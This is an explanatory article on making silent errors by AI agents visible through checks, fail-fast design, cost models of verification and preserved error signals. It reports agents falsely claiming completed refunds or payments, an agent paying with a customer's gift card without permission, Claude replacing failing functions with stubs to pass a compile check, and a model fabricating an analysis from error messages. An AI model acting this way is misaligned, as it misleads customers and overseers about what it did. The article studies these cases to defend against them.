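# Designing AI agent workflows so that silent errors become visible

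## What a silent error is and how a check is judged

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write code and process invoices. A silent error is a mistake in an agent's work that produces no failure signal a person or program would act on. For example, a refund might never reach the customer's card, or an invoice might land in the wrong supplier's account, while the logs and the agent's closing message look normal. Designers make such errors visible mostly by adding checks. A check is any procedure that compares the agent's work with something else, such as a bank record or the original document, and raises an alarm when the two don't match.

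The short definition of an agent is recent. Willison (2025) adopted it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after avoiding the word for a couple of years because everyone who used it seemed to mean something different. To start the loop, a surrounding program called the harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that issues a refund. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of a request.

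Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the full record of an agent's run and the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent reports "Your flight has been booked," that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

An agent's transcript may not match the outcome because the component that did the work also writes the report on it. In a conventional booking program, a programmer places the confirmation message after the line that writes the reservation, so a failed write normally prevents the message. An agent's closing message doesn't depend on the write in this way. The model generates it from the text so far, and a tool's error message is only part of that text, so the model can omit the error from its report.

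A structured status field does not help much if the agent fills it in. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks such as payments and shopping, agents finish by writing a status to a database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that two of the four agent designs in AppWorld's published results wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent false reports of success either. In the failed runs of one reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Advani found reasoning that the requested action should have worked, followed by a claim of completion without a check of the database.

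### How a task can end

Some bad endings are visible at once. In a crash, the program stops with an error. In an honest failure, the agent says that it could not do the task or hands the customer over to a person. In both cases, somebody knows that there is work left to do.

A false success is a silent error in which the agent reports completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. In Advani's example, an airline agent confirmed a reservation update and a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. False successes made up 36% of the failed runs in Advani's customer-service simulations. They can be hard to separate from honest failures. Advani sorted 1,730 failed runs by searching the closing messages for phrases that claim completion and phrases that admit failure, and 361 of the messages contained both kinds or neither. For example, an agent can truthfully admit that a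 refund failed and, in the same message, claim a cancellation that never happened.

Many silent errors are not false successes in this sense. If an agent enters an invoice for $1,450 as $1,540 and reports that it entered the invoice, the report is true in that the entry exists. Only a comparison with the invoice shows the swapped digits.

An error is even harder to notice when the agent reaches the correct end state in a forbidden way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. In one of their cases, a customer wanted to move a flight and have the refund go to a certificate on the account. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched the expected one. It also deducted nothing for an earlier error in the same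 conversation, when the agent told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

Cao and colleagues estimate that 27–78% of the reported successes of three models on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained at least one rule violation. The estimate relies on a language-model judge, although a manual review of 131 airline cases upheld about 94–95% of the judge's verdicts. It also treats every violation as disqualifying, so misstating baggage policy counts as much as making an unauthorized payment. A check of only the end state passes all the runs with violations. Catching the violations requires comparing the action log and the messages to the customer with the rules.

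A check can also flag good work as a failure. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The test as written counted the run as a failure, though the customer would have been better off. An alarm means that the work didn't match the expected result, and sometimes the expected result is wrong.

### Failing fast

Engineers were designing against silent errors long before language models. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied the fault-tolerant machines of Tandem Computers and argued for fail-fast modules, which either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Programmers get this behavior by making each process routinely check its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. The process then detects faults quickly, so bad data has little time to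 spread.

Gray himself raised the objection that a system of such modules might stop all the time. He separated reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing on time. Failing fast on its own improves reliability but reduces availability. His remedy was a backup process that takes over from the stopped one, plus a transaction mechanism that undoes half-finished changes so that the work can restart from a clean state. The remedy relied on a conjecture that most faults in mature software disappear on a retry. In the one experiment he ran, on the error logs of a spooler (a program that queues print jobs), only one of 132 software faults came back when a second process repeated the operation.

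That conjecture may not apply well to agents. A retry helps with a dropped connection, but an agent that misreads a blurred invoice may well misread it the same way again. A simple input check would not catch the error, because the result still has a number for the amount and a supplier's name. Failing fast only works for faults that a testable condition can detect.

Where a condition exists, the case for stopping is strong. *Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) makes this case with a program that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file, where the setting is missing because of a typing error. One version of the program uses a default of 10, and everything seems fine until customers run into slowdowns that could take days to explain. The other version stops at once with a message that names the missing setting and the file, and Shore guesses that the developer fixes the problem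 in 30 seconds. The example applies to agents because a language model can supply a default for almost anything, such as a likely tax rate when an invoice shows none.

A program can also stop work on one item without stopping the whole batch. In Shore's design for batch processing, the program catches the error on one item, pages an administrator and continues with the next. With this design, an unreadable invoice goes to a person while the program processes the rest of the month's invoices.

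### Gray failure

Fail-fast design assumes that the failing part can detect its own fault, but in large cloud systems it often can't. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service and attributes most of them to gray failure, in which at least one application that uses a system observes a problem while the system's own failure detector observes none.

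Many systems detect failures with heartbeats, regular signals that a component is running. If the module that handles requests hangs but the module that sends heartbeats keeps working, the machine appears healthy while clients wait for answers. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines lost their network connection, for instance because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats still arrived because they took a local route through the host computer, so nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

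An agent's "task complete" message is much like that heartbeat. It shows that the loop finished, but it reaches the user without passing through the database where the work should have happened. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, applied the idea of gray failure to a personal-assistant agent system and documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green. In a few of them, the model had turned an error into plausible text. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output found the problem in roughly 70% of cases, while tests and health checks found few. The study covers one system with one operator, and its count can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

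Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what the detector measures and what users experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers to measure roughly the delay an application would encounter. They do not expect to close the gap, because a cloud provider cannot track every way customers use its system, and heavy probing can burden a system that is already struggling. The equivalent for an agent is to measure where an error would affect a customer or supplier, such as in the bank account, instead of at the end of the loop.

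### A running example: 1,000 invoices

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It reads each invoice, finds the supplier in the company's records, enters the amount in the ledger and arranges the payment. At the end of the month, it writes a report for managers. Thirty items go wrong silently. These figures are invented, and a real mix of errors could look quite different.

| Silent error | Number a month | How it might arise |
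|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 9 | The agent enters $1,450 as $1,540 |
| Invoice omitted or duplicated | 6 | The same invoice arrives twice by email, and the agent enters both copies |
| Posted to the wrong supplier or account | 7 | Two suppliers have nearly the same name |
| Payment reported but not made | 5 | The bank rejects the transfer, and the agent's log reads "paid" |
| Unsupported statement in the monthly report | 3 | The report blames fuel prices for higher freight costs, and no invoice mentions fuel |

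The five missing payments are the clearest false successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the 1,000 items include the three unsupported statements, although these are not invoices.

### Detection, false alarms and what is left over

The error rate before any checking, *p*, is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of errors on which a check raises an alarm. The residual error rate, *p*(1 − *d*), is the share of all items that are wrong and raise no alarm. With a detection rate of 90%, the check catches 27 of the 30 errors. The residual error rate is then 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, so 3 silent errors remain in 1,000 items.

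A check that raised an alarm on every invoice would have a perfect detection rate and no value, so the alarms on correct items matter as well. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct items on which the check raises an alarm. If *f* is 2%, the 970 correct items produce about 19 false alarms. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

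In this example, 27 of roughly 46 alarms are real errors, so the check's precision is a little under 60%. About two alarms in five are false, even though the check flags only 2% of correct items, because correct items outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one. Precision therefore depends on how often the agent errs as well as on the quality of the check.

The detection rate is an average over kinds of error, so it can be high even when the checks miss one kind entirely. Suppose a company's checks catch every ledger and payment error but don't cover the monthly report. If they catch 27 errors out of 30, the rate is the same 90%, but all three missed errors are in the document that managers read.

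Most checks also need someone to set a threshold, and moving it improves one rate but worsens another. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier to score customer-service conversations by how much they resemble known false successes, then measured the results of flagging the top 5%, 10% or 20% for human review. Advani measured the detection and precision shown in the table. The other two columns are calculated from the share of false successes in the data, which is about 7% once honest failures and ambiguous cases are excluded.

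| Conversations flagged | Detection rate | Alarm precision | False-alarm rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 15% | 0.8% |

The same classifier can catch half of the false successes with few wasted reviews, or nearly nine in ten with about two false alarms for each false success it catches. A single "accuracy" figure would hide this tradeoff. The estimates are also fairly uncertain. At the 5% setting, the 95% interval for precision runs from 57% to 86%.

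Advani could calculate a detection rate because the benchmark comes with an answer key, which a company with real invoices doesn't have. If the company's check raises 27 correct alarms in a month, the company can't tell from the alarm log whether there were 30 errors, of which the check caught 90%, or 60, of which it caught 45%.

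## Deciding which work can be checked cheaply

Checking an agent's work can take seconds or years, and it can be much faster or much slower than doing the work. A sudoku might take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that the clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 requires trying one divisor after another, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication.

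How long it takes to check a code change depends on the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with expected ones. With a strong suite, a computer can check the change in minutes. Weak suites pass a lot of wrong code, as a later section explains. Without tests, a reviewer has to follow the logic line by line, which can take as long as writing the change.

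Checking whether a literature summary covers every assigned paper is faster than checking whether it describes them correctly. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review that a model wrote from papers the researchers had selected. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of those papers. Comparing the references with the list of assigned papers takes minutes and reveals such omissions. To check that each sentence describes its source correctly, someone has to open the papers, which can take longer than writing the summary did.

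Some work has no answer to check yet. An agent can forecast 2036 copper prices in a few minutes, but nobody will know until 2036 whether the forecast was right. Until then, a reviewer can only check the data and arithmetic behind it, or test how well the same method would have predicted past prices.

### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, used the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. He listed five conditions:

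- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Checks meant only to catch an agent's errors don't have to meet all the conditions that training requires. A pass-or-fail result is enough to raise an alarm, and a ten-minute check can be worthwhile even though it would be far too slow for training.

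A quick check often covers only part of the claim. Wei argues that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working, even though it takes engineers years to build. A layperson would notice a broken page, but probably not a security hole that exposes private photos. Checking a finished sudoku grid covers the whole answer, but a program has to work for every possible input, and a person clicking around tries only a few. The untested inputs matter most when an attacker is looking for one that breaks the program.

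"Verifiable" can mean two things. In a blog post on verifiability, Kim distinguishes problems that people can check as they stand, such as a coding task with its own tests, from problems they can check only with privileged information, such as a competition answer key. An answer key helps to train and score a model on old problems, but new work, such as an invoice, comes without one. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that anyone can easily check the agent's next piece of work.

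### When delegating saves time

Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes by hand. If an agent does it instead, the person spends *c* minutes checking the result. The agent gets the task wrong with probability *p*, and the person then spends *r* minutes redoing it. If the check catches every error, delegating saves time on average when

*c* + *pr* < *h*

If a task takes 60 minutes to do or redo by hand and an agent fails at it 20% of the time, delegating it with a 10-minute check takes an expected 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes. With a 50-minute check, the expected time is 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand even though the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The break-even check time is (1 − *p*)*h* = 48 minutes, where *p* is the agent's failure rate and *h* is the time the task takes by hand.

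The person could also send failed work back to the agent and recheck it until it passes. If each attempt fails independently, the expected time is *c*/(1 − *p*), or 12.5 minutes with the 10-minute check. The break-even point is still 48 minutes. The actual time may be longer, because an agent can repeat its mistake.

Real checks also miss errors. If the detection rate is *d* and each missed error eventually costs *L* minutes of work or its equivalent in money, the condition becomes

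*c* + *pdr* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *h*

The last term on the left is the residual error rate times the cost of a missed error. The table uses the same task and a 10-minute check that catches 90% of errors.

| Cost of a missed error | Agent, no check | Agent, 10-minute check | By hand, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 min | 21 min | 60 min |
| 2 hours | 24 min | 23 min | 60 min |
| 8 hours | 96 min | 30 min | 60 min |
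| 40 hours | 480 min | 69 min | 60 min |

When a missed error wastes half an hour, checking takes more time than it saves. Checking starts to save time when a missed error wastes about two hours, and at 40 hours doing the task by hand is the better choice. That last result depends on the person never making a mistake. If people working by hand leave an unnoticed error in 1% of tasks, and each error wastes 40 hours, the expected time per task by hand rises to 84 minutes, and the checked agent is the better choice again.

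The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions and following up on false alarms, and companies will usually have to guess *p* and *L*. Even rough guesses can rule out a bad arrangement, such as a 50-minute review of an hour's work.

### When reviewers can't keep up

The formula also assumes that a company can always find time to check, but in software that time is becoming scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the main codebase.

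The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. In their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 at April 2026 usage levels. Total output per active developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement.

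The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers reached only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

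An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or none at all, so the share of errors that such reviews catch is unknown. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so a flat rate can't rule out an increase in silent errors. The review figures also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues present them as trends, not causal estimates.

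Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, warns readers to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." He proposes automating the checking as well. How well that works depends on whether a machine can check what matters.

### Proofs with and without a machine check

A recent release of mathematical proofs includes both kinds of work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. An earlier batch, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*,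 included a Lean proof for every result.

Without a Lean version, specialists have to read the proof, and the result can still be uncertain. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts responded, the company considered at least five of the ten attempts likely correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

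According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts from the October batch and withdrew three others within a day. The withdrawals were due to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean check, which make up more than half of the total, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported. These accounts don't break down the corrections by whether a manuscript had a Lean proof, so they can't show how many errors Lean prevented.

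The Lean versions took extra work to produce. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. Anyone with Lean can rerun the check.

The difference in how much effort checking takes also suggests an order for releasing work. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Experts could then have used their limited time to check the rest in smaller batches.

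### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner relied on an existing check when he ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner, who created Bun, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He guesses that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

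The new version added more than a million lines, too many for one person to review closely. But Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old version and the new one. Willison (2026) noted that this let them serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of the program must pass. On one Linux system, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after the suite passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

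Sumner added other checks besides the suite. Before translating all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the changed code without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked whether they were catching real discrepancies and compared much of the old and new code himself.

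Nineteen known regressions (features that had worked before and now failed) still got through. The team has since fixed them, but there may be others that no one has found. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that tested a condition also updated a list of files. Zig ran the line in every build, but Rust removed it from the release build that users receive, so the update worked in the debug build and failed for some users.

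### Making a task cheaper to check

Bun's developers had built up their test suite before the port began, so the $165,000 doesn't include its cost. Wei recommends this kind of preparation because an answer key or a set of tests makes every later check faster. In the earlier example, cutting the check from 50 minutes to 10 saves 40 minutes a task. If the preparation takes 20 hours, the time saved makes up for it after 30 tasks.

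A company can also ask the agent for a certificate, which is extra output that makes a result quick to confirm, such as a Lean proof. If an agent reports that two invoices are duplicates, it can give both document numbers so that a person can compare them. A claim that a month's invoices contain no duplicates has no such short certificate, so someone has to search the whole month to confirm it.

When a result has no certificate, intermediate values can help someone check it. Suppose an agent reports that freight costs rose 12%. A manager can't check that figure by itself, but if the agent also gives the two totals, $40,000 and $44,800, the manager can check the arithmetic in seconds and compare each total with the ledger. If one total is wrong, the manager knows where to look. Kim suggests that agents could create checks for parts of a problem as they work.

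Splitting work into smaller units reduces how much has to be redone after an error. If the 60-minute task consists of six 10-minute parts and an error affects only one of them, the person redoes 10 minutes of work instead of 60. With a 10-minute check of the whole task, the expected time for checking and redoing falls from 22 minutes to 12. But checking each part separately can miss errors that involve more than one part. For example, two batches of invoices may each be correct on their own but contain the same invoice.

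When an agent's mistake would take a long time to fix, as with sending a payment, the agent can prepare a reversible draft instead, such as a list of payments that a person releases at the end of the day. Correcting a wrong amount on the list takes minutes, while recovering money from a supplier can take weeks. In the table above, reducing the time lost to a missed error from 40 hours to 2 lowers the expected time for the checked agent from 69 minutes to 23. The draft only helps if someone finds the error before the payment goes out.

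### Cheap checks that measure the wrong thing

A check can be fast and consistent but measure something other than the quality of the work. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that this has happened to academic peer review. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which did little harm while writing well took effort. Language models now produce competent prose on demand, so it no longer separates good papers from bad ones. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. The same advice applies to an agent's closing report, because clear prose there doesn't show that the work was done well.

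An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for all the code to compile. Claude swapped functions that had errors for stubs, placeholders that don't do the function's job. Either repairing a function or replacing it with a stub would reduce the number of compiler errors. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours.

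Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to check that this is the intended statement. Epoch AI, a research organization, assembled 68 open problems for testing AI systems and had AI write the Lean statements for 18 of them. It warned that these statements may still contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

The written paper can also differ from the Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case, the result may well be true, but Lean has not checked the argument people are reading.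 Lean doesn't test originality either. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of OpenAI's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its initial press release.

A designer can find such gaps by writing down a specific wrong result and working out whether the check would catch it. In the invoice example, counting the ledger entries would reveal a missing invoice, but not that the agent had entered $1,450 as $1,540. The bank's payment list would reveal a transfer that never happened, but it would look normal if the money went to a supplier with nearly the same name.

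## Keeping error signals from being lost on the way

Many silent errors are visible when they first occur. Suppose a bank rejects a payment and returns the message "account closed." The company's payment tool catches the error to avoid a crash, records it in a log that nobody reads, and returns "ok" to the agent, which then reports the invoice as paid. Fixing the payment tool is often easier than building a check to find unpaid invoices later, because the bank already reports the failure.

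### Exceptions that disappear

When a step fails, most programming languages raise an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Catching a specific exception makes sense if the program can deal with it, for instance by retrying a dropped connection. A broad exception handler catches every kind of error, including ones the programmer never thought of. If the handler does nothing, the program continues as though the step had worked.

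AI coding tools write a lot of these handlers. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated code checkers on 302,579 AI-authored commits (saved code changes) in 6,299 public projects. About 9% of the commits introduced a problem. Broad exception handling was the most common one, with 41,374 cases, and it made up about 15% of the problems in Python code. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a handler for the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored any failure to load a data file. That handler was gone within hours, but about 23% of all the problems the study tracked were still in the latest versions of the projects' code.

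These counts don't show that AI tools are worse than people, because the study had no human comparison. The AI commits also removed slightly more maintainability problems, the category that includes broad handlers, than they added. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared AI and human code using a scanner that looks for code that hides failures. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 AI-attributed files, compared with 0.242 in 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. For exception handling, the counts were 263 in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human-written ones. Parris's example of typical AI code is a function that returns the status "ok" whether or not it saved the data.

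Parris suggests that training may cause this, because human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong result, but the study didn't test that explanation. It also relied on Parris's own scanner, and the two sets of files may differ in purpose. Catching errors is more useful in a web server than in a math library, and some of the flagged handlers may be deliberate. An earlier comparison of 300 files on each side found a smaller gap overall and almost none in Python.

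Ordinary tests can miss a bad handler because it only runs when something else fails. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 4,882 pull requests by coding agents, found weak test coverage of error handling in both Java and Python. A code checker looks for the pattern in the text of the program, so it doesn't have to trigger the failure. Liu and colleagues used Pylint, which anyone can run on each change to Python code. They inspected 99 problems of all kinds that their checkers had flagged, and about 86% were real.

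### Five classes of silent failure

Wu designed and operates a personal-assistant system that lost error signals in several other ways. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which used language models to turn notes and news into digests for the owner's messaging apps. Wu investigated every known silent failure between April 9 and June 2, 2026, and sorted the 22 incidents by how the error went unnoticed.

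| Class | Incidents | Unnoticed for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between computers | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A command that exists on Linux was missing on the Mac that ran the system |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | Days | A function looked for a file in three places, and the file was in a fourth |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | Hours to days | An alert gave an error code but not the reason for it |
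| Fabrication | 4 | Hours to days | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | Up to 60 days | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule |

The misplaced file shows how a default can hide missing data. The file held settings for filtering information, and when the function couldn't find it, the system ran unfiltered for five days. A log line recorded this, but nobody read it. The tests passed because the programmers had arranged the test files based on the same wrong assumption. In another incident, a weekly review job lost its connection to the model and filled the review with leftover headings, but its status file still recorded that the model had written the text.

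An error can also reach a person without its cause. The evening digest failed two days in a row because daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota, but the owner saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway." The provider's response included the reason, but the first program to receive it wrapped it in a general 502 error. The next program read only the short error text, and the last one passed on only the code and its standard description, so the owner didn't know what to fix.

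The 60-day silence involved a backup to an external drive, which failed because the Mac's security settings denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The same settings blocked the tools meant to find the cause. These tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log. An invoice agent could make the same mistake when it searches an archive for duplicates. If it doesn't have permission to read the archive, the search returns nothing, just as it would if there were no duplicates.

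A job that never starts leaves even less evidence. Programmers had written, tested and deployed an analysis job, but nobody added the line that would run it each day. The job produced no error or log, and two programs that should have detected the omission had bugs.

### How an encoding error became a "platform crisis"

The clearest of Wu's fabrication incidents began in a nightly job that looked for connections among about 290 notes. A model extracted the main points from the notes, and a second step combined them into a digest.

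1. Text copied from a website contained a malformed character. The program that was writing a request to the model hit the character and stopped halfway.
2. The incomplete request went out anyway, and the receiving program rejected it with an HTTP 400 error, the standard code for a bad request.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to standard output, the channel that programs use for results. Diagnostics belong in a separate channel called standard error.
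4. The script that had called the function treated everything on standard output as main points from the notes, so it stored the error messages in a cache.
5. The model in the second step received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" and an instruction to find connections. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis," named after the company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

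The error was still visible at step 4, but as data instead of an alarm. The most important repair was a few characters of code that sent the logging function's messages to standard error, which keeps them out of the model's input. Wu also made the system clean up malformed characters and, as a last line of defense, added prompt instructions against inventing facts, though these can't restore the missing notes.

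### What found the failures and what didn't

People found roughly 70% of the incidents by noticing oddities such as a shallow digest or one that never arrived. The system's 4,286 tests found almost none, partly because Wu selected only silent failures, and an error that a test caught would never have become one. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's automated audit, as it stood before each one, could not have prevented any of them. It might have given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that no check covered. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. An audit like this is useful against known errors, but it will probably miss the first instance of a new kind.

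For months, 67 of the checks ran empty code and passed every time because the program read their instructions from the wrong field. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check.

The exact figures may not apply to other systems, partly because this operator was unusually attentive. Nobody independent classified the incidents or judged what the new checks would block. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system and write both the incident reports and the paper, which is still a draft. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the account. The individual chains of events are stronger evidence than the percentages, because a designer can look for the same weak points in another system.

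### When the wrong value looks right

Preserving error signals can't help if a tool returns a wrong value with no sign of trouble. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, measured how agents handle such values and how much a visible error helps. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products to viewers, and stopped each run at a chosen tool result. They replaced that result with a plausible but wrong one in one version, replaced it with an obvious failure in a second, and left it correct in a third, then let the agents continue freely. The agents could recover by calling the original tool again, which could return the correct value.

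The benchmark has 167 such sets of three. The table gives the range across ten models. An agent "noticed" a problem if it pointed one out in its reasoning and then took a step to fix it.

| Tool result the agent received | Noticed a problem | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | Not applicable | 72–83% |
| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

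A wrong value roughly halved agents' success rate. Making the failure obvious raised the rate by about 21 percentage points on average, which is good evidence for keeping error messages intact. But agents still failed nearly half the tasks when they could see the error.

In one run with a wrong value, the user had read an article whose category the researchers had changed from finance to pets. The agent found nothing about either topic in the user's video history and took the lack of finance videos as support for an interest in pets. It then recommended cat food and litter.

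Agents that noticed a problem often didn't repair it, and many never called the original tool again. When agents noticed the wrong value, they completed 66% of tasks if they repeated the call and 39% if they didn't. Of 147 runs with a repeated call, 87 got the correct value, and the other 60 got something that matched neither the correct value nor the planted wrong value.

Some agents then misused good evidence. One agent had to find the last comment in the opening part of a live stream. It noticed a problem with its request, called the tool again and got the correct start and end times. When another tool returned no information about where the opening ended, the agent assumed openings last ten minutes and chose the wrong comment. Other agents altered the corrected information while selecting from it, or added claims the evidence didn't support.

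Zhang and colleagues tried an intervention called State Checker, which prompts the model to treat every tool result as possibly wrong and to consider verifying it. This adds a reasoning step before each use of a tool result. They tested it with three models on 81 of the cases. All three detected more errors and repeated more calls, with GLM-5.2 more than tripling its rate of repeated calls. But they completed few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

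These results suggest that an agent's doubts are more useful for flagging errors than for correcting them. If an agent questions a supplier's account number, the harness can hold the payment and fetch the number again, or send the invoice to a person.

The success rates are probably too low, because a strict language-model judge scored the answers. In a sample of 100 runs, a majority of human raters accepted 89 of the answers, while the judge accepted 69. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable, because the same judge scored all of them. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because a real tool with a lasting bug would return the same wrong value every time the agent called it.

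### Success, failure or unknown

A tool can keep an error from being mistaken for data by returning its status in a separate field that a program can read. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, has such a field. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error covers problems such as a failed connection to another service or a date in the wrong format. The tool reports an execution error in an ordinary result, with a field called isError set to "true" and a message about what went wrong.

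Under the Model Context Protocol, applications should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but they don't have to pass on protocol errors. According to *Errors*, a guide to the protocol's TypeScript library, the model never sees protocol errors. A proposal on the protocol's website moved invalid arguments, such as a flight date in the past, from protocol errors to tool execution errors, so that the model can read the message and choose another date.

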